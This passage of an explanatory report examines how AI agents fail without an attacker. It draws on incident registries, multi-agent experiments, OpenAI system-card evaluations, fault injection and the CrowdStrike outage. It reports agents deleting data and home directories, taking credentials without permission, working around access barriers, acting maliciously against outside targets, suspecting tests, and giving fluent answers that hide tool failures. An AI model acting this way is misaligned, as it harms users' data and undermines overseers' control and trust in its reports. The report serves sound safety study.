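The fourth group is peculiar to language models. In the best example, a malformed character in some text from the web cut a request short, and the server returned an error message. A logging function wrote this message to the same output channel as the data, so the next program stored it as if it were a finding. Another model then received these findings, with instructions to look for themes across about 290 notes. It found many error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although there was no crisis at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The system sent this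 analysis out in its usual digest. The most important repair changed a few characters to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". When a program crashes, its output is missing and somebody may ask why. Here the digest arrived on time and read well, so there was no such sign of failure.

The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, yet a person reading the output discovered about 70 per cent of the silent failures. Some discoveries began with a remark as vague as "this digest looks shallow". Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would block at least a partial repeat of 13.

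He also separates the trigger of an incident from the flaw that spreads it and the gap that hides it. In the Hugging Face case, the malformed character was the trigger and the shared output channel spread the damage. Other malformed characters will always turn up, so fixing only the trigger achieves little. Similarly, if the shop corrected only its rule about surnames, the agent could still delete 1,500 records for some other reason.

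The study's explanation of how failures happen is more convincing than its percentages. It covers one system, one computer and one unusually attentive reader, and it counts only failures that somebody eventually noticed. Tests look ineffective partly because the study did not classify a failure as silent if a test caught it. Wu and his AI collaborator, Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents with no independent check, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu has published all 22 incident reports, so others can at least redo the classification.

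### Errors that travel between components

The crisis that never happened passed through several programs before it reached a reader. A much broader study suggests that agent software often breaks at the joins between its parts. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects and analysed a sample of 385 by hand. (This is a different Shah from the author of the Google DeepMind paper.)

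Of the 361 faults with a coded root cause, 28 per cent came from mismatched data formats, where one component produced output that the next misread or could not read. Another 22 per cent came from changes in outside software the project depended on. The shop's confusion of dollars and cents belongs to the first group, as does a bug in which an agent framework produced dead links to research papers because nothing checked the identification numbers it received.

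The researchers then looked for faults, symptoms and causes that tended to occur together. Some symptoms strongly indicate their cause. For example, 26 of the 28 installation failures came from changes in outside software. A run that stops halfway is much less informative, because errors in calling the model and errors in carrying out an agent's steps both had this symptom. The researchers infer that faults from early steps often appear only later, somewhere else. Of 45 crashes from errors that no part of the program had handled, 19 had a root cause in how the software passed errors along. These patterns do not prove that one thing caused another.

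For someone estimating losses, the delay between the error and the crash matters most. An agent that reads a wrong value at step 3 and crashes at step 40 has acted on that value 37 times, and the crash will be reported at step 40. The study doesn't show how often this does real damage. Well over half of the sample came from frameworks, the toolkits for building agents, and many of the faults only stopped the software from installing or starting, which is inconvenient but safe. When the researchers surveyed 145 developers about their classification, several said it covered too little about the connections between agents.

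### Do more agents mean more checking?

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that nine agents often catch fewer mistakes than one.

In their main experiment, agents used 400 artificial patient records to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave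 each to a coder agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did, by 59 percentage points. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models don't always make worse teams, however. In a second experiment, where agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, and the others lost between 12 and 17.

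The researchers had another model look for signs of checking in the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Each coder had finished its own part, but none was responsible for making sure the program caught the sick patients. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in human bystanders since the 1960s. On average across the models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. When the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the problem and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points.

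That fall is suggestive but doesn't prove the explanation, because the researchers randomly assigned the agents' arrangement and only observed the checking. In the recommender experiment, the same three behaviours explained just 16 per cent of the difference, and that result was not statistically significant.

They also tried several remedies. The table gives each remedy's average improvement in the safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, and includes the single agent for comparison. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first experiment and the share of articles that were accurate in the second.

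| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, but was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The lead and document together did best among the team arrangements in both experiments. The lead alone was very effective on sepsis but did almost nothing for the recommender. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either.

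All five models are Anthropic's, and other companies' models may behave differently in teams. The tasks also forced a choice between safety and cost, so a low score could reflect a different priority as well as a missed mistake. A prompt gives the safety lead its role. The lead makes a team more likely to find a bad deletion rule before it runs, or to notice it sooner once it is running. But if the lead also approves the rule, only the database's own limits can keep the loss below 1,500 records.

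## How common are these failures, in the field and in tests?

Public records of AI incidents can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they include failures but not the total amount of work done. The records are also incomplete, since a company rarely has a reason to announce that its own agent deleted something. Tests do provide error rates, but for tasks that researchers designed to be difficult.

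### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

The most careful public count is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidate events. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. They included a record only if they could fetch a supporting web page and quote the passage that established the event. They excluded another 52 leads that failed this test from every statistic.

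They also recorded whether a real party had suffered a real consequence, which they call realised harm. A researcher who shows that a crafted email can make an office assistant leak files has demonstrated a danger, whereas Replit's agent, also in the registry, caused realised harm by deleting a database that somebody was using.

In 92 of the registry's 487 records, no adversary supplied the trigger, and 87 of those 92 involved realised harm. Another 110 were attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, 92 of them with realised harm. The remaining 285 were flaws that researchers had reported or demonstrated, only 5 of them with realised harm. Failures without an adversary therefore make up 19 per cent of all records but 47 per cent of those with realised harm.

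The two percentages differ so much because of how events become public. Security researchers look for ways to attack agents and publish what they find, usually before anyone is harmed. Nobody looks for and publishes self-inflicted failures on a comparable scale, so these tend to become public after they have caused a loss. The registry contains just five self-inflicted failures that caused no loss, and there must have been far more near misses than that.

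In 38 of the 92 failures, a generative AI system acted with no adversary involved, and 34 of those caused realised harm. Another 44 involved autonomous machines in the physical world, which the registry also covers but whose control software is not generative AI. In the remaining ten, the system did not itself take the harmful action.

The 34 cannot be turned into a failure rate, because Kumar and colleagues have no count of how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed. The same number would be alarming among 1,000 agents and negligible among ten million. The records also depend heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24 per cent involved realised harm. Leaving out a single prolific security website raises that share to 31 per cent, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent.

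The registry can't show which limits were missing either. News reports seldom cover safeguards that work, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish how any safeguard performed. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

One curator assigned or settled the labels. A second person checked them all but could see the first person's answers, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest. They refused to publish a risk score, which would have made better marketing, and that counts in their favour.

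### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

Among the registry's 336 records where a generative system acted, the share with realised harm is 8 per cent for both assistants and agents that needed approval, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues do not interpret this pattern as cause and effect. The table gives the records with realised harm out of all records of each kind.

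| How the event became public | Assistant | Needed approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no adversary | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Flaw reported by a researcher | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |

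The bottom two rows hardly ever involve harm, whatever the autonomy. They account for 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Most of the pattern therefore comes from researchers having examined assistants more than they have examined fully autonomous agents. In the row for failures with no adversary, harm does not rise with autonomy at all. (It does rise for attacks in the wild, from 24 of 35 to 17 of 17.)

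The researchers also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of rows. The figures became 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, so the steep rise disappeared. They put little weight on these numbers because some cells contain only one or two records.

Another problem is that the curator labelled each system's autonomy by what it did in the event, regardless of the product's description. An agent that skips an approval step and deletes a folder would presumably be labelled more autonomous because it skipped the step, so the label partly describes the failure.

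An agent that works unattended may fail more often per task, and it can certainly do more damage before anyone notices, but a collection of reported failures can't show how large either effect is.

### A benchmark made only of attacks

The registry is more useful for identifying what tests omit. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that Zhan and colleagues published in 2024. In each task, an agent uses a tool for a user, and the tool's response contains an attacker's instruction. In the clothing shop, this would be the supplier's price file with a hidden instruction in it. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacker cases, for a total of 1,054 tasks.

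All 1,054 tasks involve an attacker, and they cover only three of the registry's twelve types of system: office assistants (434 tasks), web browsing (434) and coding (186). An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still make mistakes that need no attacker, such as confusing dollars with cents or deleting married couples from the customer list.

InjecAgent was built to test for hidden instructions, so this is not a criticism of it. But a good score is misleading if a company treats it as evidence that an agent can safely work on a database unsupervised. According to Kumar and colleagues, two other well-known benchmarks don't fill the gap, because AgentDojo's security cases are also synthetic attacks and AgentHarm tests whether an agent will help a user who wants to do harm. They compared only InjecAgent in detail, however, so the comparison doesn't establish how much testing without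 attackers happens elsewhere.

### Larger counts, weaker evidence

Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for Cyera, a data security company. Their paper, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, reports 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker.

The figures are hard to use because the published categories add up to 218 cases, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain how that number relates to the totals of 344 and 188. The categories are poor access control or bypassed safeguards (59 cases), exposed data (22) and "real-world damage" (137). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did the first sorting through a series of prompts, and the research team then reviewed the results by hand. Halamish and Tokarev don't report how often the team changed the model's classifications.

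Some individual entries look doubtful too. Their article, published on 28 May, reports that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but Railway had restored that data a month earlier. It also lists three runaway loops as separate incidents, each of which cost $47,000. It seems more likely that one story changed as people retold it than that three companies received the same bill. Kumar and colleagues built their merging step to catch this kind of duplication.

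Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. They plausibly connect this to the spread of coding agents. More agents doing more work would produce more failures even if each agent had become more reliable, and people may also have become more eager to post about them. Cyera sells protection against such failures, so it has an interest in making the increase seem as large as possible.

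The rough ranking within the 137 cases of damage probably holds despite these objections. Deletions of data or code are the largest group, with 65 cases, followed by 30 service disruptions, 23 silent corruptions of data and 19 financial losses. The count of silent corruptions is likely to be much too low, though, since a subtly wrong database is easier to miss than a deleted one.

Surveys can estimate how common incidents are because they also count organisations that had none. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey report on how organisations manage AI agents, found that 65 per cent of organisations reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. The effects included data exposure (61 per cent) and operational disruption (43 per cent). Token Security, which sells tools for managing the identities and credentials of software, commissioned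 the survey. The Alliance's public summary does not give the wording of the questions, so "incident" could mean anything from a lost database to an agent someone forgot to register. The summary also does not separate attacks from self-inflicted failures. Because the 65 per cent is a share of organisations, it does not show how often individual agents fail, and an organisation that runs 10,000 agents has more chances to have an incident than one that runs ten.

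The companies that run the models could better estimate how common these failures are, because they know how much work their agents do. OpenAI took a small step in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. These selected cases help explain how things go wrong, but they don't give a failure rate.

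### OpenAI's test for destroyed work

Tests can produce a rate because the tester knows how many times the agent tried. The one closest to the failures at PocketOS and Replit is OpenAI's destructive-actions evaluation, which it introduced in February 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to try something destructive when a user edited files while the models were working. For example, the shop's programmer might ask an agent to tidy up the price tool, then fix a bug in the same file by hand while the agent is still working. If the agent finds text it did not write and restores its own version, it erases the programmer's fix.

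OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to undo users' edits through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits during each attempt, and the coding model earned a reward if it did not undo them. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex software for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The evaluation measured whether the model preserved the user's changes and avoided destructive actions.

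By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported two scores. The first, "avoidance", measures whether the model leaves the user's changes and data alone. The second, a combined score, also requires the model to complete the task correctly, which matters because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect avoidance score.

| Model | Avoidance | Avoidance and correct result |
|---|---|---|
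| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's. If the scores are shares of test runs, overwrites rose from 12 to 17 per hundred runs, an increase of about 40 per cent. The two models' equal combined scores don't show this increase, because a run that ends with the wrong result and a run that destroys the user's work both count as failures, though they are very different outcomes for someone deciding what access to give an agent.

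The comparison may not be entirely fair to Sol, because OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious. For GPT-5.6 it dropped those instructions and relied on training, to give the model more autonomy. The tasks are also deliberately difficult, so the 17 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary sessions end with lost work.

### Would it have caught the home-directory deletions?

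OpenAI published those scores on 9 July, and Codex deleted most of Matt Shumer's files the next day. The test probably could not have predicted this, because it covers a different kind of error. In the test, the danger comes from a conflict over something the agent and the user are both working on. In the deletions that OpenAI later explained, the model confused a temporary folder with the user's home directory during a cleanup, with no conflicting edit involved.

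A test for that error would need a command line that behaves like a real one, valuable files outside the project folder, and a task that calls for a temporary home directory. Many test environments have no such files. If an agent finishes its task and then wipes an empty home directory, an automatic grader that checks only the project will record a success.

OpenAI had come close to describing this hazard. Its February card warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can lead to dangerous operations such as rm -rf, but the training it then describes concerned conflicting edits. The July card warns that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although OpenAI called the absolute rates low.

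Rare errors are difficult to find even with the right test. If a failure happens with probability p in each run, it takes roughly 3/p runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An error that occurs in one session in 10,000 would therefore need about 30,000 test runs, but in a product with a million sessions a day it would occur about 100 times a day.

By the same rule, a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can conclude only that the true rate is probably below one per cent.

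### Tests that look more like work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers destructive actions as one category in a broader test, rather than in a separate section. In this test, agents use realistic workplace software for email, project management, sales and similar work. OpenAI made the tasks hard with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user before acting.

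| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with the policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

(The categories must use different sets of tasks, since Sol's rate for unauthorised transactions is twice its overall rate.)

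Astra did much better than Sol, and the policy helped Sol a great deal. But the policy is still only an instruction, like Jason Lemkin's code freeze, and it did not reduce service disruption, where both models' rates rose a little, perhaps by chance. These results can't be compared with the 17 per cent of overwrites, because the tasks and the definition of a failure are different. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published later, on 17 November, covers newer models.

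OpenAI's other approach comes closest to a field rate. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models continue from there. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring system then rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

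Sol received 73 flags at level 3, about one for every 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one for every 1,600. Neither received any at level 4. At those rates, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would get a serious flag every day or so with Sol and about every day and a half with Astra.

One of Astra's flagged cases closely resembles PocketOS. A user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent looked through a running service's settings, found a secret token, took it without permission and used it to read messages as that service. Astra was flagged for searching out credentials more often than Sol was, against the general trend.

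These rates have several limitations. A flag is a judgement about behaviour, and many flagged actions would cause no loss. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, so it may well miss honest mistakes, where the model misunderstands the situation and its reasoning looks innocent. The tools were simulated, and when another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time (50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart). Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, but excluding the tasks where either model did so hardly changed the comparison. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about its own use of the model and says they do not directly measure safety elsewhere.

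Even 54,218 tasks is a small sample for the rarest accidents. If an agent wiped a home directory once in 100,000 tasks, a simulation of that size would have about a 42 per cent chance of containing at least one case.

Outside testers have found problems where OpenAI's own tests showed none. Astra never attacked the decoy that OpenAI planted next to a set of very hard hacking challenges. But when the UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, it took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Stating more explicitly that the internet was off limits reduced this to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the Institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

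### Breaking things on purpose

Testing for self-inflicted failures requires something to go wrong, so engineers deliberately introduce faults to see how a system copes. This is called fault injection, and engineers have done it to hardware and software for decades, for example by cutting a network connection in the middle of a payment. Chaos engineering extends the idea to whole services, often while customers are using them. Engineers first write down a measure of normal operation, such as the number of orders per minute, then cause a limited disruption and check whether the number stays steady. Netflix made the practice famous in the early 2010s with a program that switched off its own servers at random during working hours.

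Kumar and colleagues name four things to disturb when testing agents without an attacker: the workload, the state of the data, the permissions and the recovery. For the shop's agent, a tester could make the customer list ten times longer, merge some of the duplicates by hand halfway through, remove the agent's permission to delete, or make the restore fail. The tester would then count the customers wrongly removed from the list. These tests can all run in staging with invented customers.

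OpenAI ran several experiments of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, although it does not call them fault injection. The simplest gives an agent a task that normally needs a web search and makes the search tool unavailable. The agent fails if its final message does not admit this. In figures that OpenAI added on 29 September, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8 per cent of the time and Astra 1.6 per cent, both at their highest reasoning setting. Sol's failures are a laboratory version of Wu's "fail-plausible" digest: the tool breaks, and the reader still receives a fluent answer. (The card's original text put the gap between the two models at only tenfold. OpenAI had revised the test in between, which shows how much such numbers depend on the details.)

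Another experiment starts just after the agent has met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI notes that most of the test situations were low-stakes and that it had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the agents. The agent at PocketOS also met a barrier at the start, a credential that did not work.

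OpenAI also tested its "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, by changing something in the middle of a task, for instance by withdrawing a permission. The agents responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which permissions had explicitly changed. By the 3/p rule, 17 successes out of 17 are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 18 per cent, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

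The most informative result may come from a test in which OpenAI gave the agents a first task, five related tasks and a final task in the same environment, and often changed what they were allowed to do without telling them directly. The agents overstepped the limits of a task in 8.6 per cent of runs, usually in a minor way such as carrying information from one task into another. With ten related tasks in the middle instead of five, they did so in 19.7 per cent of runs.

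If each task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate from 8.6 per cent to about 14 per cent. The increase beyond that could be chance, or it could mean that an agent with more old permissions and half-relevant facts in its memory is more likely to mix them up, which would make later tasks riskier. OpenAI saw no severe violations in either version.

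### One success, or no failures?

All these experiments report averages, which can hide whether an agent handles the same task correctly every time, and that is what operators most need to know. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may complete a task correctly once and fail at it the next time. Repeated-run consistency measures how far the results agree when the same agent does the same task many times under the same conditions.

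Suppose two agents each succeed in 90 per cent of runs. Agent A always succeeds at nine of the shop's ten weekly jobs and always fails at the tenth. Agent B has a 10 per cent chance of failing at each job. The manager can learn not to give agent A the tenth job, but can't predict which jobs agent B will fail. The chance that agent B gets one particular job right eight weeks in a row is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent.

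Researchers score repeated runs in two ways. One counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the other only if all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chances of solving the task are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k respectively. Over 12 attempts, an agent with a 20 per cent success rate has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while an agent with a 95 per cent success rate has only a 54 per cent chance of succeeding every time.

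Tests of attacking ability often use the first score, because an attacker needs to get in only once. When OpenAI measured how well GPT-5.3-Codex could break into practice systems, it made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported a score based on 12 tries. A company that runs an agent on its customer list every night needs the second score, because eleven good nights don't bring back the records the agent deletes on the twelfth. The company also needs to know what happens in the runs that fail. An agent that stops and reports an error in 5 per cent of runs is a nuisance, but one that deletes the wrong records that often is unusable unless something outside the model prevents the deletion.

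## What does cyber defence do when there is no intruder?

Several standard security controls do nothing when a trusted agent makes a mistake with a valid credential, because they work by detecting signs of an adversary. Other controls restrict or undo actions regardless of who takes them, so they help against mistakes as well as attacks.

### Nine controls and an honest mistake

The shop's agent that deletes married couples' records as duplicates has a real task from the manager, a genuine credential and permission to delete. The table shows how nine common controls would respond to it.

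| Control | What it does | Does it act on the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checks that a request comes with a valid credential | No, the credential is valid |
| Intrusion detection | Looks for known signs of attack, or for unusual activity | Rarely, unless the volume of deletions is unusual |
| Malware scanning | Looks for malicious programs | No, the agent uses ordinary ones |
| Input filtering | Looks for hostile instructions in incoming text | No, the instruction came from the manager |
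| Threat modelling | Lists, in advance, who might attack and how | Only if the analysts add mistakes to the list |
| Least privilege | Gives each account only the permissions its job needs | Yes, if the mistake falls outside the job |
| Network separation | Prevents some systems from connecting to others | Yes, if the wrong target is on the other side |
| Logging | Records what each account did | No, but it shows afterwards which records are gone |
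| Backups | Keep copies of the data | No, but they can undo the damage if they survive it |

People most often expect intrusion detection to help. The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers, and frequently sends it new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these rules identify "indicators of adversary behavior", and an agent doing its assigned job shows none. Software that looks for unusual activity has a better chance. But an agent that removes duplicates every week always deletes many records, and the PocketOS deletion was a single request that took seconds.

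Malware scanners can also miss this kind of harm, because the command that erased Matt Shumer's files comes with every Mac. Some scanners do react when any program changes or erases many files quickly, as ransomware does, and these might happen to catch an agent.

Developers also train models to ignore hostile instructions, and the models have become good at it. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gives Sol a perfect 1.000 against known attacks hidden in connected services and 0.910 against those hidden in search results and the output of other tools. Sol still deleted Shumer's files, and OpenAI says nobody had tricked it into doing so.

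Least privilege is much more useful, but it can't prevent mistakes made with access the job requires. The shop's agent has to be able to delete customer records, so it can delete the wrong ones even if it has only the permissions it needs. At PocketOS, the mistake was well outside the job, so a narrower token would have stopped it.

Network separation protects a database only if it blocks the route the dangerous command takes. If the shop's staging computers can't connect to the production database, an agent in staging can't delete anything there directly. But PocketOS's agent sent its request to Railway's API instead of connecting to the database, so a barrier between staging and production would have made no difference unless it also blocked access to that API.

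Ransomware gangs try to destroy a victim's backups before they demand money, so security teams recommend keeping a copy that everyday credentials can't delete. PocketOS needed that kind of copy, and Railway happened to have one.

### Why two safeguards may be worth less than they seem

If two independent checks on the shop's prices each miss one bad change in 100, together they miss one in 10,000, because the second catches 99 in 100 of those the first misses. That figure applies to bad changes that happen by chance. A supplier who wants cheap coats can search for a change that both checks miss. If one kind of bad change in 10,000 gets past both, and the supplier can try 1,000 kinds a day without anyone noticing, the supplier will find it within ten days and can then use it every time. Against such a supplier, it matters whether such a change exists and how hard it is to find, rather than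 how often it comes up in ordinary work.

OpenAI uses both kinds of reasoning in the same system card. For destroyed work, it reports an average score over many tasks. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, it reports the defence's worst-case success rate and notes that a larger attacker budget makes the test harder. It also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and planned to keep searching after release. Nobody would look for honest mistakes that way, because no one is searching for ways to cause them.

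The multiplication can also be wrong with no adversary, if one cause defeats both checks. Suppose the shop has a second agent review the first one's deletion rule, and both run on the same model. If the first agent treats a shared surname and postcode as proof of a single customer, the second may well do the same. If the second misses half of the errors that the first missed, instead of one in 100, the two together miss one bad rule in 200, which is 50 times as many as the multiplication gives. The half is an invented figure, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that code review between agents did not reliably help, which is consistent with agents missing the same errors.

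A check is more useful when it works differently from the model it checks. For example, the database rule that protects recent customers doesn't depend on how the model identifies duplicates.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Airlines, hospitals, banks and television stations lost systems they depended on. The outage was a self-inflicted failure of cyber defence and a good example of a single cause disrupting many organisations at once.

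In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way for its Falcon software to detect attacks that abuse the channels programs use to pass messages to each other. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a detection rule could examine, but the code that supplied the data provided only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule's 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never needed to look at that field.

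On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st field. There was no 21st value, so Falcon read past the end of the list into other memory and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and block more than an ordinary program. A crash there brings down the whole computer.

Four checks missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases, a stress test and several successful live deployments, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a program that examined the new rules before release, also missed it because its checks were based on Falcon receiving 21 values. If four checks each missed one fault in 100 and failed independently, all four would miss only one fault in 100 million. But three of these checks used the same wildcard, so none of the three could have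 found this fault, however often CrowdStrike repeated them.

CrowdStrike released a corrected file 78 minutes after the faulty one, but computers that had already crashed couldn't receive it. Falcon starts early when Windows boots, to catch malware that does the same, so affected computers crashed again on each restart. Technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Many of the disks were encrypted to protect their data from thieves, so each of those computers also needed its own recovery key. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike.

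The customers' own security could hardly have prevented the crash, because the update was genuine and came from a supplier they had trusted with deep access to their machines, much as PocketOS had trusted its agent. A search for exploitable weaknesses might also have missed the fault. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company and an outside reviewer confirmed that an attacker could not exploit it.

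CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields, made the software check the length of the list before reading it, and added tests without wildcards. Staged release is the most important change for any other fault of this kind. New rules now go to a small group of computers first, then to larger and larger groups, with a pause at each stage to see whether anything breaks. Customers can also choose when and where to accept updates. Staging delays rules that are meant to respond quickly to new attacks, so computers in the last group stay exposed a little longer, but that delay seems justified after what happened in July 2024.

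### Do the security frameworks presume an attacker?

Security specialists can fairly say that they have never cared only about intruders. Their classic goals are to keep secrets secret (confidentiality), data correct (integrity) and services running (availability). Deleting a database damages integrity and availability no matter who does it, although under some definitions, such as that of Avižienis and colleagues, only unauthorised changes are a security matter.

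Insider-risk teams deal with harm caused by an organisation's own staff, including careless employees as well as thieves. In 2024, the security company Trend Micro applied similar thinking to AI. It divided "rogue AI" into malicious, subverted and accidental kinds, and listed misconfiguration and poor testing among the causes of the accidental kind. But it observed that accidental risk often comes from a weakness that is neither an attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, nor a vulnerability on OWASP's lists.

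Many companies use the ranked risk lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community led by a nonprofit foundation, as a baseline. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) claims that OWASP's guide to agent threats "assumes an attacker is present", and that all seven failure modes Microsoft added to its taxonomy in 2026 also assume one. Cyera grants that a newer OWASP list includes failures with no adversary, but calls them edge cases. The claim is worth testing because Cyera published the article to promote a product for this problem.

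One OWASP entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, contradicts this because it covers damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The triggers it lists include harmless but badly written prompts and a poorly performing model, as well as attacks. The root causes it lists are too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. One remedy is to give an agent that recommends products read-only access to the product table and nothing else. Another is to have the receiving system, rather than the model, authorise each action. Either principle would have helped at PocketOS.

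The only worked scenario in the OWASP entry is still an attack: a malicious email tricks a mailbox assistant into forwarding private messages. OWASP says logging and rate limits can reduce damage but not prevent it, and it gives no advice on backups or undoing actions.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of that list. OWASP (2026) says it weighed expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in the same announcement, says expert opinion and the incident data match most clearly on this risk. Prompt injection, in which text given to a model changes its behaviour in unintended ways, stayed in first place. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* suggests that experts were more worried about it than the incidents alone would justify.

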